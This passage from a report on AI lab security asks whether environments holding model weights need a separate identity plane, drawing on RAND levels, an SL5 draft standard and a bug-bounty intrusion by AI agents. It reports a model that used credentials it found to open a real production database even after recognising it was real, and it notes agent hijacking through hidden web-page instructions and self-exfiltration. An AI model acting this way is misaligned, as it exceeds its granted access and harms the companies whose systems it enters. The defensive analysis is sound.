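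r is fixed in the model, although attackers respond to defences. A group that wants the protected accounts will attack the second plane instead once it finds that the corporate plane no longer leads to them. If this doubled r from 1% to 2%, the risk in the well-run case would rise from 2% to 3%, still below the 5% for a shared plane. Running two planes could also take the security team's time away from the corporate plane and raise q. A higher q would add little risk to the protected accounts when c is low, but it would leave the rest of the company more exposed.

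### Microsoft's advice and its own tenants

In its guidance, Microsoft treats a second identity plane as an exception. It considers a single production tenant ideal for simplicity, but supports a dedicated one when an incident in the main tenant would cause unacceptable damage even with strong controls. Its examples of what justifies the extra cost are core business functions, regulated data and national security interests. For the greatest isolation, it recommends local accounts with separate credentials, and separate devices for people who need access.

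Microsoft has been trying to separate its own tenants through the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme that covers all its products and internal systems. One of its goals is to stop intruders from using an identity to move "between tenants, environments, and clouds". In the model's terms, this is an attempt to reduce c.

The main measure of progress is what Microsoft calls cross-boundary credential isolation, which appears to be the percentage of passwords, keys and other secrets that an intruder cannot use to move from one tenant to another. It rose from about 94% in April 2025 to about 98% that November, and Microsoft put it at 98.7% in July 2026. Most of the improvement came in the first seven months, and the last links seem to be harder to remove. An attacker may need only one of the remaining credentials, and Microsoft does not say how many credentials the percentage covers.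 If it covers a million, the remaining 1.3% would be 13,000.

Other parts of the programme reduce r by removing systems that nobody looks after. By November 2025, Microsoft had retired another 560,000 unused tenants, for a total of about 6.9 million. It also created tightly controlled tenants for testing and demonstrations. By July 2026, it had removed 1.4 million unused applications, and phishing-resistant multifactor authentication protected 99.97% of its user-device combinations.

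Microsoft also uses separate devices for access to sensitive production systems. It had issued 98,000 hardened devices for this purpose by April 2025, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). By November 2025, all access to production across its tenants required a locked-down device.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Such slow progress at a company with Microsoft's resources shows how hard it is to separate tenants after staff have spent years connecting them. A lab building a new plane for 15 people has a much easier task, provided it avoids such links from the start.

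#### The separate administrative forest

Microsoft once recommended a second identity plane for administrators much more widely than it does now. It designed the Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), also called a red forest, more than ten years ago, when companies mostly ran Active Directory on their own premises. A forest is a self-contained Active Directory installation. A company with ESAE kept its Active Directory administrators' accounts in a separate, hardened forest, which the ordinary forest trusted. An intruder who took over an employee's computer in the ordinary forest would find no administrator accounts there to steal.

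Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* now reserves the design for exceptional cases, partly because it protects only the administrators of on-premises Active Directory, not Global Administrators in Entra ID or other people with access to sensitive business systems. The design is also complex and expensive to run, and Microsoft warns that this complexity creates risks of its own. Cloud-based controls are quicker to introduce and cover more people.

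Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* recommends fewer privileged accounts, temporary access, stronger protection for administrators' devices and only a few, closely monitored ways to gain powerful roles. Most companies can apply these measures within one identity plane.

The first reason for retiring ESAE has little bearing on a second plane built for cloud accounts today, because such a plane would cover the administrators that ESAE left out. The complexity objection still applies, and Microsoft extends its advice to cloud-based versions of the hardened forest. A high r in the model represents the same concern. A company that can't maintain a second plane properly may be better off protecting a single plane.

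Microsoft sees no urgent need for companies to dismantle an ESAE that works as intended, and accepts that the design can still suit isolated sites without cloud services, such as some critical infrastructure. Microsoft still runs a similar architecture itself, with dedicated staff and procedures, because of the "extreme security requirements" of providing cloud services to customers worldwide.

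## Should environments that hold model weights have their own identity plane?

Environments that hold model weights should have their own identity plane if the lab can keep that plane small and maintain it. Nobody can take back a stolen copy of the weights, and few enough people need direct access that a stricter sign-in is bearable. The most detailed published guidance on protecting weights does not recommend a separate identity plane, but its strictest level would be hard to meet without one.

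### What a thief keeps

Cloudflare responded to its November 2023 intrusion by replacing more than 5,000 credentials, which made any stolen copies useless. A lab can't invalidate stolen weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND based partly on interviews with more than 30 experts, notes that a thief who has the weights, computing power and the model's architecture can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The report also says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral.

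Stolen access to a model is less serious than a stolen copy, because a company can end the access by revoking the login. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations, and it saw no sign that the activity had affected its own systems.

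The size of the possible loss affects how much a lab should spend on separation. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If a theft would cost $200 million, and a well-run second plane lowers the yearly risk from 5% to 2%, as in the previous section's example, the reduction is worth $6 million a year. For accounts whose loss would cost $5 million, the same reduction is worth $150,000 a year, which may not pay for the extra staff and devices. A neglected second plane isn't worth having even when the possible loss is large. If it raises the yearly risk from 5% to 5.5%, it adds $1 million a year to the expected loss from a $200 million theft.

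These sums leave out harm to the public, which could be much larger, and the fact that stolen weights lose some of their value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a competitor could train an equally good model two years after the theft with an eighth of the computing power. The thief's commercial advantage therefore shrinks, but a stolen model that can help with cyberattacks remains dangerous.

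The lab has its best chance to limit the damage while the thief is still copying the weights. Copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. An alert the next morning would help investigators but would not get the weights back.

### What the published guidance asks for

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 3 is meant for attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 for most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's detailed lists of controls do not include a separate identity provider, tenant or directory for weights.

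Even RAND's Level 1 includes single sign-on, because a company can reduce its exposure by "limiting the number of distinct ways to authenticate with corporate systems". This is a limited objection to a second identity plane, since the control is about corporate systems and a weight account that accepts only the second provider still has only one way in.

RAND's requirement for independent security layers, "each believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined", is a better argument for separation. Level 3 needs two such layers, level 4 needs four and level 5 needs eight. RAND doesn't apply this test to identity providers, but it fairly clearly implies that if a lab uses Okta to control both who can enter the training account and who can use the encryption keys, those protections count as one layer, because someone who controls Okta can defeat both. The lab then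 needs another layer that doesn't depend on Okta, which could be a second identity plane or a hardware limit on how much data can leave.

RAND also says that at level 3, any supplier whose services could access the weights must be as secure as the lab. An identity provider that can sign anyone in to the weight accounts seems to fit that description. RAND's list of attack methods includes taking over a "credentials authority", which it says can give attackers far more access. In a separate guide to AI security controls, RAND tells developers to restrict network access to authorised users when they store or transfer weights. That restriction depends on the security of the identity plane that determines who is authorised.

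RAND's level 5 calls for keeping weights on a completely isolated network, with outside connections only for critical production uses. Staff on such a network can't sign in through an internet service such as Okta, so the network needs its own identity system, although RAND does not say so.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns level 5 into a draft standard. It places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which have further restrictions, inside an air-gapped network (one with no outside connections). Its section on identification and authentication has a single control, which covers "AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves", the chips that run the models, but not how staff sign in. The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare and says many others are necessary, so this omission does not mean it rejects separate staff identities. Contributors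 include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but their help doesn't commit those companies to the standard.

Anthropic described its protections for weights in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop non-state attackers. The protections include two-party authorisation, limits on outgoing bandwidth, and controls on software changes and on what staff devices can run. The bandwidth limits can work no matter who has signed in, but two-party authorisation, as explained earlier, depends on the security of the two logins.

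### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), draws on the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's findings. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

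According to Anthropic, Cathedral tried for several days to break into the lab's own software and failed. It then turned to commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales, and found a way in within 12 hours, which presumably excludes the earlier attempts. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, personnel and IT systems among those the agents entered. The agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and Slack conversations about advanced AI models.

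Anthropic says the intruders did not reach model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible.

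The Anthropic case can't show whether a separate identity plane works. In its statement, as 凤凰网 reports it, Anthropic does not credit one with keeping the weights out of reach, and there are other possible explanations. The business software may have had no connection to the weights, or Anthropic may have cut off access before the agents found one. Cathedral says it limited what it accessed, so it may not have tried to reach the weights. The agents also exploited flaws in outside software, which may not have given them any control over how Anthropic's staff sign in.

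It is better evidence that a lab should not count on its corporate systems staying secure. Alex Stamos, who criticised Microsoft after the Midnight Blizzard attack and is now security chief at the AI company Cognition, told the Washington Post that Cathedral had found a serious problem. He said outside applications connected to company systems are a problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

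The Slack conversations also show a limit of separating only the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company can't lock away its research ideas as it can its weights, because the ideas are spread across code, documents, chats and people's heads. They accept that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. A lab that builds a strict identity plane for weights is making the same choice, since its research discussions will mostly stay on the corporate plane.

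### A small group, and what its members will tolerate

At level 3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. Even the higher figures are small compared with a large lab's workforce, and small groups can accept rules that would be intolerable elsewhere. For example, RAND already recommends at level 2 that people use a hardware key again for any sensitive action more than about a minute after the last check.

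But the members of that group also work on the corporate plane. Separate devices prevent malware from crossing between planes, but neither they nor a second login would stop an engineer who takes a bribe from misusing both accounts. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and a lab that spends its whole security budget on identity will have done little to reduce that risk.

The people who run the second plane may also neglect it. RAND says that alternative sign-in routes, such as those for lost passwords or urgent access, are "often more neglected and less secure". A weight plane would be the main route to the weights, not an alternative, but with only 15 users it could easily be neglected too. A named owner and regular outside testing would cost little compared with a theft.

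The hardest objection to answer is that researchers under pressure will find ways around the second plane. Suppose a researcher with a paper due has to wait a day for access. If someone with access to the weight plane copies a model checkpoint to the evaluation account as a favour, anyone who controls Okta can steal it there. RAND describes a similar failure at Uber, where attackers found user data in backups kept in a less secure, non-production environment.

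#### Limits for each person fail together

Forbidding such copies is necessary, but researchers are more likely to obey if they have a convenient alternative. RAND suggests a server that lets them run any code but lets very little data out. Most researchers could then keep their ordinary Okta logins and would not need an account on the weight plane.

The lab has to set the output limit on the assumption that an attacker may control the identity provider. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month, for up to 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. An attacker who controls Okta can impersonate all 50 researchers and finish in 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the full size, because compressed or partial weights may be useful. On that assumption, the theft takes two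 months.

RAND's other example is much safer. It caps the total output to all users combined at 1% of the weights' size per year, or 10 gigabytes for the same model. Extracting a tenth of the model would then take ten years, however many researchers the attacker impersonates. The cap has to be part of the weight environment, where Okta's administrators can't change it.

### Identities for pipelines and AI agents

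Programs need access to the weights too. Training jobs save them, inference servers load them to answer requests, and a deployment pipeline installs the code for both. If one of these programs has its identity in the corporate plane, it can become a link between the two planes, like the application that Midnight Blizzard used, so the lab should create all of these programs' identities in the weight plane.

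An administrator of the training account can still take over a program's role and decrypt the weights. The control for AI accelerators in the *SL5 Standard* points to a solution. Each chip holds a secret key from manufacture and uses it to prove which chip it is and what firmware it is running, a process called remote attestation. The lab could release its decryption keys only to chips that pass this check and run approved code, so having the right cloud role would not be enough to decrypt the weights.

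The technology is not yet ready to stop the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs treat physical attacks as out of scope. The technology may already be a useful extra barrier against an intruder who has only taken over some logins.

Approved code is only as safe as the approval process. The draft standard bans interactive coding inside the enclaves and requires the lab to test and sign all code before it enters. At level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles weights takes effect. The delay is particularly useful against an attacker who controls the identity provider and can propose a change as one engineer and approve it as another within minutes. It gives the real engineers a day to notice, but they need a warning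 that doesn't go through the corporate email system.

#### Agents

AI agents are harder to contain than pipelines because they choose their own actions. An agent often works with the login of the engineer who started it. If the engineer has sessions open on both identity planes, the agent may be able to use both. Anyone who can influence the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, may then have the same access.

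Agents can also find credentials that nobody gave them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. In one incident, according to GovTech, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials for a real company and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary agent should be less likely to do this. A lab should still assume that an agent may use any credential it can reach.

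Each agent should therefore have its own identity, which works only in the environment where the agent runs. Thiergart and colleagues would keep AI-written experiments out of the enclaves and run them in confined environments with few privileges.

However, the lab's best agents may run on the weights it wants to protect. The model then has to work inside the enclave while its experiments run outside, and everything it writes for them uses some of the limited outgoing bandwidth. The draft standard suggests having the model send out only high-level plans for less capable models outside to follow. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this first version has no measures specific to that threat.

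### One lab and one weight environment

The lab in the earlier examples has six AWS accounts behind one Okta tenant. An earlier section considered moving only the training, encryption-key and management accounts to a second provider. That would not protect the weights, because programs in the inference account can decrypt them too, so the weight environment has to include the inference account.

The simplest arrangement is a second AWS organisation with its own management account, which brings the total to seven.

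| Account | Identity plane | Who or what can enter |
|---|---|---|
| First management account | Corporate | A few infrastructure administrators |
| Corporate | Corporate | Staff |
| Evaluation | Corporate | Researchers and AI agents |
| Second management account | Weight | Two or three administrators |
| Training | Weight | About 15 staff and approved training jobs |
| Inference | Weight | The same staff and the model servers |
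| Encryption keys | Weight | Two people who look after the keys |

Researchers and agents in the evaluation account send requests to the model servers and get text back, but the account holds no copy of the weights. If the lab moves its existing accounts instead of creating new ones, it must also remove the role that lets the first management account administer them.

Someone who takes over Okta can still do a lot of harm. They can read research discussions, use the models under any researcher's account and submit malicious code for approval. But they can't sign in to the training or inference account, so to reach the weights they have to attack the weight plane separately or get their code past its reviewers.

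#### Criminals

If criminals are the main threat, a second tenant with a vendor the lab already uses is probably the best choice. The best-documented criminal attacks did not need a flaw in the provider's service, and a tenant with no guests, shared applications or synchronised users would block the routes they took. The lab's security team also knows the product, which makes neglect and mistakes less likely.

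A small lab may not have enough staff to run even that. It should start by removing the management and encryption-key accounts from Okta, limiting how much data can leave the training and inference accounts, and securing its one Okta tenant.

#### States

A second tenant is not enough protection against a state, as Storm-0558 showed when it used a stolen Microsoft key. Intelligence services can attack a different vendor too. While the weights remain in AWS, local users with hardware keys are the better option because they depend on no company other than AWS. Managing them would be tedious but feasible, since fifteen people and four accounts mean at most 60 logins.

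Local users would close one of a state's routes to the weights, but several others would remain, including AWS itself. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet even level 4, which requires the lab to keep weights on physically separate machines. A lab that expects to be a top target of a capable state would have to move its weights to an isolated network and run its own identity provider there. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 unachievable, but the *SL5 Standard* aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

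RAND's rule for lost keys at that level is the opposite of the usual advice on emergency access accounts. It allows no backup access, so if the people responsible lose a key, nobody can read that copy of the weights again. The lab will still have the weights if it keeps another copy under a different key.
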